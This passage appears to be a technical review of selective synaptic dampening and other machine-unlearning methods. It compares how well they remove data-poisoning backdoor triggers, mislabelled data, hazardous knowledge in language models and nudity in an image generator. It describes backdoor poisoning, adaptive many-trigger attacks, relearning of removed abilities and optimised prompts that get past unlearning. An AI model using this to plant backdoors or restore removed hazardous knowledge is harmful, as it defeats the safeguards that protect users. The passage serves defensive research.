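Any method that trains on the remaining data has the same problem. Fine-tuning, Bad Teacher and SCRUB all failed in this way. SCRUB alternates between pushing the network away from its original outputs on the forget set and keeping it close to them on the remaining data. Bad Teacher has the further problem that it pushes the network towards random answers, when the owner wants correct ones.

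### Why SSD can work

SSD never trains on the remaining data, so it can't relearn the trigger. The undiscovered poisoned images could still protect parameters from dampening by raising their importance scores on the full training set. Schoepf and colleagues argue that averaging over the whole set makes this effect small. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a parameter that is 1,000 times more important for those images than for the others still has an importance ratio of about 91, far above the usual threshold of 10.

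The number of poisoned images the owner has found hardly affects this ratio. If the known images are typical of the rest, the parameter's score on them is about the same whether there are 50 or 500. In the $1/f$ limit, $f$ is therefore the share of the training set that is poisoned, including images the owner hasn't found. The limit is 500 when 0.2% of the data is poisoned and 50 when 2% is. If an attacker poisoned 10% of the data, the limit would fall to 10, and SSD with α = 10 would change no parameters.

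The task also suits a method that can only shrink weights. The network can still recognise the features of a frog, but the trigger overrides them, so weakening the response to the white pixels is enough to restore the right answer.

### The first results

SSD restored accuracy on the triggered test images when only 10% of the poison had been found, and the results were similar for all three amounts of poison. It also worked on PCam, a set of lymph node scans in which the network has to detect cancer that has spread. Retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher again did poorly there until the owner had found most of the poison. SCRUB did much better than before because PCam has only two labels, so pushing the network away from the wrong label leads it to the correct one.

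Removing the poison with SSD also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Averaged over the different shares of the poisoned data that had been found, the drop was 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while none of the other methods lowered accuracy.

SSD also needed a lot of tuning. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of α and λ for every data point, with α ranging from 0.1 to a million, and kept the best. Among the combinations that preserved the most accuracy, only a few removed the trigger. One run took 1.8 minutes on average, so 50 separate runs would take 90 minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. Reusing the importance scores would shorten the search.

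Their way of choosing the best combination may have caused some of the damage. It gave equal weight to accuracy on validation images and to the share of known poisoned images whose predicted class changed. Schoepf and colleagues point out that some poisoned images, about a tenth in CIFAR-10, were already in the attacker's chosen class. An image of an aeroplane with white pixels and the label "aeroplane" should still be classified as an aeroplane, but settings scored higher if they damaged the network enough to change that prediction. Schoepf and colleagues suspect this explains some of SSD's worst results, in which accuracy fell by as much as 20 points.

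### Why confused classes are harder

In the second task, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and did the same with maples and oaks in CIFAR-100, leaving the pictures unchanged. SSD failed completely on this task. On CIFAR-10, none of the 50 combinations produced a network that classified cats and dogs better than the unedited one, no matter how many of the swapped labels the owner had found.

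They looked for the reason in the importance ratios. In the poisoned network, a few weights had ratios of around 800, but in the confused network no ratio reached 200. Their explanation is that a few weights connect the white pixels to the attacker's class, whereas the confusion between two classes involves many weights that the network also needs for other purposes. (A ratio of 800 is well above the limit of 100 for 1% poison. They may have compared the forget set with the retain set, as their description suggests, or used the batch averaging in SSD's released code.)

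A more basic obstacle is that the network never learned a correct answer for SSD to uncover by shrinking weights. Half the cats are labelled "dog" and half the dogs are labelled "cat", so the labels contain no information about which animal is which, and the network had no reason to learn the difference.

Retraining can help even when the owner has found only some of the mislabelled images. If the owner finds half the swapped labels and discards those images, 2,500 cat images still have the right label and only 1,250 have the wrong one. This correct majority grows with every further error the owner finds, which is why retraining improved steadily on this task. On the trigger task, it did nothing until nearly all the poisoned images had been removed.

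### A better threshold and a better score

Schoepf and colleagues repeated the trigger experiments with PTN search, which loosens α until the network stops giving most of the known poisoned images their false label. They combined this search with the scores from SSD, LFSSD and XLF. They also added a harder test in which the owner has found only one poisoned image.

The table gives averages over both datasets and all amounts of poison. "Healed" is accuracy on test images containing the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a network retrained without any poison. The other columns give the change in accuracy on ordinary test images, in percentage points.

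| Method | 10–100% found: healed | Accuracy change | One image found: healed | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLF with PTN | 93.7 | −1.4 | 68.0 | −1.3 |
| LFSSD with PTN | 92.5 | −2.6 | 60.6 | −5.9 |
| SSD with PTN | 87.5 | −3.8 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| SSD, settings from the original search | 83.4 | −5.7 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Retraining | 40.7 | 0.0 | 19.5 | +0.1 |
| No edit | 18.2 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 |

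XLF beats the original SSD results by ten points. About four of those points come from PTN search, and the other six come from changing the score. Most of those six come from replacing the loss with the network's output, which LFSSD already does. XLF's own refinement mainly reduces the damage to ordinary accuracy.

The average for retraining combines very different results. When the owner had found all the poison, retraining healed 99.99%, compared with 94.5% for XLF, so retraining is still the better choice for an owner with a complete list and enough time. XLF did less than a percentage point better with the full list than on average, which fits the argument that the share of poison found hardly affects the importance ratios.

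When only one mislabelled image was known, SSD did not change the network, probably because the network had learned the false label so well that the image produced almost no loss gradient. If every parameter's score on that image is below its full-set score, the dampening factor's upper limit of 1 leaves all the parameters unchanged, however low α is set. LFSSD and XLF avoid this because they measure the output, which does not vanish when the loss does.

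XLF's 68% varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and depended on how quickly the search loosened the threshold. XLF healed 50% with smaller steps and 81% with larger ones. Accuracy on a single image can only be 0% or 100%, so the search stops as soon as that image's prediction changes, which may be before the trigger is gone. Larger steps overshoot this point and remove more of the trigger.

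The search adds little computation. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, XLF with PTN took about 11 seconds on average, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

### Other triggers and larger datasets

Schoepf and colleagues then used the same settings on a Vision Transformer. They tested it on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and on Imagenette, which has ten of those classes. Besides the fixed white patch, they used a patch in a random corner and a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. They again poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 images in each dataset.

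The table gives the percentage healed, averaged over shares found from 10% to 100%. The change in ordinary accuracy is in brackets. Both edits use PTN search.

| Dataset and trigger | No edit | Retraining | SSD | XLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 12.6 | 25.8 (+0.2) | 86.0 (−4.7) | 97.3 (−0.5) |
| Imagenette, moving patch | 56.3 | 65.4 (−0.5) | 74.7 (−12.4) | 97.7 (−1.6) |
| Imagenette, wave | 14.3 | 26.2 (+0.3) | 28.8 (−0.2) | 80.8 (−2.1) |
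| ImageNet, fixed patch | 11.0 | 39.8 (0.0) | 68.1 (−2.2) | 70.8 (−0.4) |
| ImageNet, moving patch | 53.8 | 70.6 (+0.2) | 69.7 (−4.6) | 96.9 (−0.5) |
| ImageNet, wave | 43.9 | 65.1 (+0.1) | 75.7 (−6.2) | 68.0 (−0.7) |

XLF did well against both kinds of patch on Imagenette, but the wave was harder to remove. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that a network can separate a patch from the rest of the picture more easily than a pattern that runs through the whole picture. On ImageNet, XLF was only three points better than retraining at removing the wave. SSD removed more of it but lowered ordinary accuracy by six points.

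In three of the six rows, the unedited network already classified about half of the triggered images correctly, so the attack had only partly worked. XLF's 97% against the moving patch is therefore a smaller improvement than its 97% against the fixed patch on Imagenette.

Results were even less reliable with a single known image. For the fixed patch, XLF healed 72% on Imagenette but only 38% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 38 points. No method removed the moving patch using one example, as expected, since one image shows the patch in only one corner.

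### Wrong labels in delivery records

Data can also be wrong without an attacker. Schoepf and colleagues tested ASSD, which sets its threshold from the size of the forget set, on networks trained to predict whether an online retailer's orders would arrive early, on time or late. They gave between 0.25% and 10% of the training records a random wrong label, then used ASSD to make the network forget all of those records. They repeated this for 100 random sets of errors and three sizes of network, and measured accuracy on the most recent fifth of the orders.

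These are the test accuracies for the largest network, which had five layers of 250 neurons:

| Wrong labels | Unedited | Fine-tuned | Retrained | ASSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 85.95 | 85.94 | 86.19 | 85.98 |
| 1% | 86.00 | 86.21 | 86.77 | 86.61 |
| 2.5% | 86.18 | 86.11 | 86.48 | 87.10 |
| 5% | 86.39 | 86.34 | 86.64 | 86.86 |
| 7.5% | 86.51 | 86.60 | 86.85 | 85.36 |
| 10% | 86.56 | 86.54 | 86.73 | 82.53 |

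ASSD raised accuracy by up to 0.9 points at error rates of up to 5%, but lowered it by four points at 10%. The accuracy of the two smaller networks hardly changed at 10%. Schoepf and colleagues attribute the drop to ASSD having to change many parameters when there are many errors, with no further training to repair the damage.

The gains probably did not come from forgetting the errors. The wrong labels did no visible harm, since the unedited network's accuracy rose slightly as the error rate went up. At error rates of 2.5% and 5%, ASSD also beat the network retrained without the errors, whereas perfect forgetting would only match it. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that training on some errors and then removing them makes a network more robust. Alternatively, shrinking some of the weights may reduce overfitting no matter which records are chosen for forgetting. Running ASSD on randomly chosen,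 correctly labelled records would distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment did not include this control.

### Shared patterns and isolated errors

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) classify corrupted data by its regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common, and by the share of the corruption that the owner has found. Images with the same trigger have high regularity, two swapped classes have medium regularity, and random wrong labels have low regularity.

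They tested a range of methods on all three kinds of corruption, using 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images, of which between 10% and 100% were identified. Instead of SSD, they used its successor from *Potion*, XLF with PTN search. The table gives averages over all three kinds of corruption for a ResNet-9 with half its usual capacity. The last column is the product of the other two measurements in each run, averaged over all the runs.

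| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly (%) | Accuracy on clean test images (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| XLF with PTN | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| No edit | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |

Used with PTN, XLF removed triggers well but severely damaged the network on the other two tasks. Accuracy on clean images averaged 53% overall, so if it stayed near 89% in the trigger runs, it must have averaged about 35% in the others.

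PTN's 20% target makes this failure severe. A few weights control the response to a trigger, so the network soon stops assigning the false label to most poisoned images. A network that has memorised 1,000 unrelated errors probably stores them across many weights, so the search keeps loosening the threshold until it has damaged most of what the network has learned. PTN's original tests left out mislabelled images because such images share nothing that a method could remove.

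The damage was smaller when the data had fewer errors. On Imagenette, with 100 corrupted images, XLF with PTN kept 72% accuracy on clean images, compared with 80% for the unedited network. It still scored lower than retraining, with 42.6 compared with 51.5.

REM avoids the problem by giving the corruption somewhere else to go:

1. It adds new, untrained neurons to the network.
2. It trains the original part to forget the known corrupted images.
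3. It trains the enlarged network on the whole dataset, corrupted images included. All the known corrupted images pass through the same set of new neurons, and every other image passes through its own random selection.
4. It deletes the new neurons.

The third step encourages the network to store the corruption in the new neurons, including what it relearns from images the owner has not found. In one run on the trigger task, the original part of the network gave the attacker's label to 99% of the poisoned images at the start and about 10%, the chance rate, at the end. However, REM needs the training data and up to a quarter of the original number of training passes, whereas SSD needs neither once the owner has stored the full-set scores.

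### SSD among newer methods

The original SSD is no longer the leading method, even for removing triggers. A later version, XLF with PTN, has replaced it in several comparisons, and newer methods now outperform that version on some tasks.

One of these comparisons, *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), considers an owner who has a small substitute set but no access to the training set. In tests on ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer, XLF with PTN often failed to remove the trigger, even with 500 search steps, and in some runs it severely damaged the network. The substitute set may have been too small to give reliable full-set scores. The other method, which finds a direction in which the weights move as the network learns the corruption and then subtracts it, did better in every setting.

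*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* reports good results for RELOAD, which resets selected weights and then trains on the remaining data. With 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, RELOAD restored high accuracy on triggered images even when the owner had found only ten. This is surprising, because training on the 90 undetected images should teach the network the trigger again. On CIFAR-100, RELOAD did worse than Bad Teacher, which had failed in the original benchmark. Such large differences between studies suggest that the ranking of methods depends heavily on implementation and tuning.

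Specialised defences may work without a list of poisoned images. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran one, anti-backdoor learning, on a CIFAR-10 training set with 10% poison. It flagged 450 images, all of them poisoned, and reduced the trigger's success rate to 3.3%. This was a single run, with far more poison than in the SSD tests. The same team also tested rules that use known poisoned images to find others, as Goel and colleagues had suggested. One rule starts from 45 known images out of 450 and flags the 675 most suspicious images in the training set.

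A white patch is also an easy attack to undo. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods against several kinds of attack, some that lowered accuracy in general and others that made the network misclassify one particular image. No method undid all the attacks, even when given the complete list of poisoned examples.

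One of their attacks adds different random noise to each poisoned image and leaves its label unchanged. To test whether a network has forgotten the noise, they compute how its loss changes with each pixel of the clean image, then check whether the result correlates with the noise they added. For a network that never trained on the noisy images, the correlation should average zero. Because the noise differs from image to image, SSD has no shared pattern to find, so this should be a hard case for the same reason as random label errors.

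An attacker who knows that the owner will use SSD could exploit this by using many triggers instead of one. Goel and colleagues list such adaptive attacks as future work, along with the problem of clean images that the owner wrongly flagged as poisoned.

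## Relearning, and use beyond image classifiers

A network that no longer labels any picture "rocket" may have lost the ability to recognise rockets, or only the link between that ability and its output. Forget accuracy is zero in both cases. The difference matters if someone retrains the network, because a remaining ability could return after a few updates.

A relearning test checks whether the edited network still holds information about the data it was meant to forget. The tester trains the network briefly and tracks its accuracy on that data. Any network can learn a class from enough examples, so the tester compares it with a model that was retrained without the forgotten data and then given the same images for the same number of steps. If the edited network becomes much more accurate than the retrained one, something from the original training probably survived. In a stricter version,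 the new training data contains only related or harmless material and nothing from the forget set.

### The direct test of SSD

Muizz and colleagues appear to have run the only published relearning test of SSD. They used SSD at their tuned settings to remove single classes from a ResNet18, then trained the network for ten steps on a few images of the forgotten class mixed with retained images. Without the retained images, the network could score well by giving every picture the forgotten label. The table shows test accuracy on the forgotten class, in percent, averaged over five classes. Before this training, SSD had reduced that accuracy to zero on all three datasets.

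| Dataset | Before SSD | SSD, relearning from 5 images | Retrained, same 5 images | SSD, relearning from 25 images | Retrained, same 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-20 | 89.0 | 41.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.0 | 40.2 | 1.2 | 52.2 | 6.6 |

Training on five images restored about half or more of the SSD model's lost accuracy, while the retrained model learned almost nothing from them. Forgetting with UnAct, the rival method from the same paper, was no more durable overall. The UnAct model regained accuracy more slowly than the SSD model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20 but faster on CIFAR-100.

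On a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10, forget accuracy after five relearning steps was 33.6% for SSD, 87.3% for UnAct and zero for the retrained model. SSD's forget accuracy was already 14% after the edit, so relearning raised it by only about 20 points.

The way SSD shrinks weights may explain the quick relearning. On CIFAR-10, with α = 8 and λ = 1, the $1/f$ limit implies that every selected weight keeps between 10% and 12.5% of its value. Because SSD shrinks these weights by nearly the same factor, they keep their signs and roughly their relative sizes, and further training only has to scale them back up.

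Muizz and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the features entering the last layer as input, to separate the forgotten class from the others. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random picture of the class above a random picture of something else. On CIFAR-10 the score was 0.992 both before and after SSD, and 0.977 for a model retrained without the class. Features learned from the other nine classes are enough to pick out the tenth, so the probe can't show what information about the class SSD left behind.

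The probe result also complicates the relearning test, because a retrained model with such useful features would be expected to learn the class faster than it does. Part of the reason may be its output layer. A network with an output for a class it never sees learns to push that output down on every picture, whereas SSD mostly shrinks the weights leading to it. The retrained model may therefore start the test at a disadvantage unrelated to what either network retains. Resetting those output weights in both networks before the test would remove this disadvantage, but the paper reports no such control.

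Slow relearning wouldn't prove deletion either. Muizz and colleagues' baseline only disables the forgotten class's output, by setting its bias to −10,000. Ten steps at their learning rate of 0.01 would hardly move that bias, so the masked network would probably pass the relearning test without having forgotten anything.

Still, the direct evidence suggests that SSD's deletion is not durable. That evidence comes from one trained network per dataset and covers only the forgetting of whole classes. The test did not include LFSSD, ASSD or XLF, and nobody seems to have tested whether training on harmless data alone after SSD causes relearning.

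### Relearning after other methods

Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) restored forgotten classes without any images. They fed random vectors into the network's last layer and kept those it classified most and least confidently. They relabelled the least confident ones as the forgotten class, left the other labels unchanged, and trained only the last layer on both groups.

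Several methods proved vulnerable to relearning, but only some recovered more than a retrained model did. Dehghani and colleagues review Bad Teacher and SalUn, among other methods, but not SSD. They also cite work in which training on the retain set alone undid the forgetting of individual examples.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues tested which harmless data best restores what a language model was made to forget. They made a model forget ten invented authors, then trained it on other material and asked for the authors' full names. Training on questions with the same wording about different authors restored the names more readily than training on other facts about the forgotten authors. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter. These experiments used gradient ascent, NPO and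 SCRUB, which all make a model forget by training it further. There seems to be no equivalent test of SSD on a language model.

### SSD on language models

Two papers have used SSD as a baseline for removing dangerous knowledge from language models. In both, a trained method did far better.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The unlearning methods did not use these questions. The forget set was research papers for biology and material from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. The paper's method, RMU, trains a few layers so that the model's internal activations change on hazardous text but stay close to their original values on ordinary text.

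After SSD, the seven-billion-parameter model Zephyr still answered 50.2% of the biology questions and 35.0% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 40.7%. RMU brought the biology and cybersecurity scores close to guessing and roughly preserved general performance.

Those figures come from the revised paper. In the first version, which used a forerunner of RMU, methods that train the model had mixed results. One of them, SCRUB, lowered the biology score to 45.2%, compared with 55.2% for SSD, and kept a higher MMLU score, 53.7% against 41.5%. Another, LLMU, left the biology score at 59.5% and reduced the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00, while SSD reduced it to 5.48.

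Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, tuned each method on the two-billion-parameter model Gemma and reported the strongest forgetting that kept at least 99% of the model's MMLU score, a strict limit on damage. They used only questions that the original model answered correctly regardless of the order of the options, so its scores on MMLU and on the material to be forgotten both started at 100%.

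| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 99.44 | 99.68 |
| Gradient ascent | 99.44 | 99.35 |
| NPO | 97.95 | 99.35 |
| SCRUB | 94.97 | 99.35 |
| RMU | 50.00 | 99.47 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.64 | 99.34 |

SSD removed the answers to about three of 522 questions. On Zephyr it had removed more but had also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 17 points, so neither experiment produced a setting that was both effective and safe. Plain gradient ascent did no better than SSD under this limit.

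Muhamed and colleagues designed the best method in the table, which applies an importance ratio to features instead of weights. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For these features, the Fisher information is proportional to the average squared activation, so the method can score them without gradients. It selects the features with the highest ratios of importance on the forget text to importance on ordinary text. When an unusually large share of the words in a prompt activates these features, the method sets them to a large negative value.

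The result can't show that the ratio works better on features than on weights, because the method also checks each prompt to determine whether to intervene. The method leaves the original weights unchanged, so it deletes nothing, and anyone who has those weights can remove the guardrail.

### A topic instead of a list

SSD was designed for cases where the owner can list the data to be forgotten. In these tests the forget set only gives examples of a topic, and the edit has to generalise to questions outside it. Research papers on viruses also differ from general text in vocabulary, sentence structure and layout, so a parameter that helps the model read scientific prose could have a high importance ratio even if it stores nothing dangerous.

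The comparison data has to compensate for this, but it is much more limited than the full training set SSD usually uses. Both language-model papers used Wikipedia text as the retain set for training or scoring. *The WMDP Benchmark* notes that such text doesn't specify exactly which knowledge RMU should keep, and the model did lose much of its accuracy on virology and computer security after RMU. This problem isn't specific to SSD, but SSD has no training step that could correct a bad selection of parameters.

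Shared parameters make selection harder. Muhamed and colleagues describe models as storing several features along the same internal dimensions. If the same weights encode knowledge of bioweapons and ordinary biology, their importance ratios will not stand out. A high α then leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, while a low α removes the ordinary biology along with it. It is also hard to know when to stop, because retraining a large language model without the topic, as a reference for comparison, is too expensive.

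### A smooth rule for image generators

The eval-learn software library applies its threshold-free version of SSD to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text prompts. The owner describes the unwanted concept in a few prompts, such as "nudity" and "naked person", and the software computes one set of importance scores from these and another from harmless prompts. It then multiplies every weight in the image-generating network by

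$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha r}, \qquad r=\frac{F_{\text{forget}}}{F_{\text{retain}}}$$

The table gives the fraction of a weight that this rule and the original one keep, using the same ratio $r$ for both.

| $r$ | Original rule, α = 10, λ = 1 | Smooth rule, α = 1 | Smooth rule, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.009 |
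| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With α at 1, the smooth rule treats highly specialised weights almost exactly as the original does, but it also changes shared weights, which the original leaves alone. The smooth rule has no jump at the threshold, so a small error in a score can no longer make the difference between keeping a weight and nearly deleting it. The drawback is that it changes almost every weight in the network.

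The documentation warns that most weights in an image generator contribute to every concept, so at α = 100 the rule cuts a shared weight to about 1% of its value and the generator produces coloured static. It recommends α values between 1 and 20, and 10 to 20 varied harmless prompts for computing the retain scores. If none of those prompts uses a particular ability, the weights it depends on may get low retain scores and shrink along with those for the unwanted concept.

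The paper behind the library, by Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, cites Foster and colleagues for SSD but does not derive the smooth formula. One possible justification is that it minimises

$$F_{\text{retain}}(\theta'-\theta)^2+\alpha F_{\text{forget}}\,\theta'^2$$

where $\theta$ is the old weight and $\theta'$ the new one. The first term is elastic weight consolidation's penalty for moving a weight that the retained abilities need. The second penalises whatever remains of a weight that the unwanted concept needs. Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta'$ to zero gives the library's formula.

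eval-learn's *Eval-Unlearn Leaderboard* compares 12 ways to stop Stable Diffusion from producing nudity, and this version of SSD has the highest average score. The table sets it beside MACE, another one-step edit, and the four methods that train. The attack columns give the percentage of attempts that still produced nudity, first with prompts from a standard test set and then with prompts that an attack program had optimised. The image-quality measure, FID, compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better.

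| Method | Standard prompts | Optimised prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, smooth rule | 0 | 8 | 157.9 |
| MACE | 4 | 8 | 133.2 |
| AdvUnlearn (trained) | 6 | 25 | 126.2 |
| CoGFD (trained) | 16 | 50 | 129.9 |
| CA (trained) | 20 | 50 | 126.8 |
| ESD (trained) | 0 | 0 | 242.1 |

SSD blocked more nudity than three of the four trained methods but produced worse images than those three. The fourth, ESD, blocked all nudity, but its images were much worse than SSD's. SSD's first place means little, since its average score was 0.808 and MACE's was 0.804. The success rates for optimised prompts are all close to multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that the test used only about a dozen prompts. The leaderboard includes no relearning test and no row for the unedited generator, so readers can't tell how much each method reduced image quality.

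### Whether to edit selectively

Selective changes may still be a good idea for language models, despite the poor results there. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on hundreds of small experiments, argues that avoiding damage works better than repairing it afterwards, because repair takes a lot of computation and misses some of the harm. In one example, training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France also weakened "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as much, apparently because the model was losing something about capitals in general.

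The report's preferred method still trains the model, but at each step it changes a weight only if the gradients for forgetting and for keeping other abilities have the same sign. The report combined this with a technique that repeatedly restores the unwanted ability so that training can keep removing it. The combination beat the previous best method by 40%.

The same report lists direct edits among its failures. The team tried deleting weights according to their importance, which worked much better than deleting whole neurons, but the effect did not survive further training. Allowing only changes that shrink weights also failed. SSD combines both ideas, selecting weights by importance and shrinking them, though neither experiment tested SSD itself. Another experiment, like SSD, located its targets only once. It repeatedly attacked the unwanted circuit, which worked surprisingly well at first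 but stopped working as the model changed and the circuit's original location went out of date.
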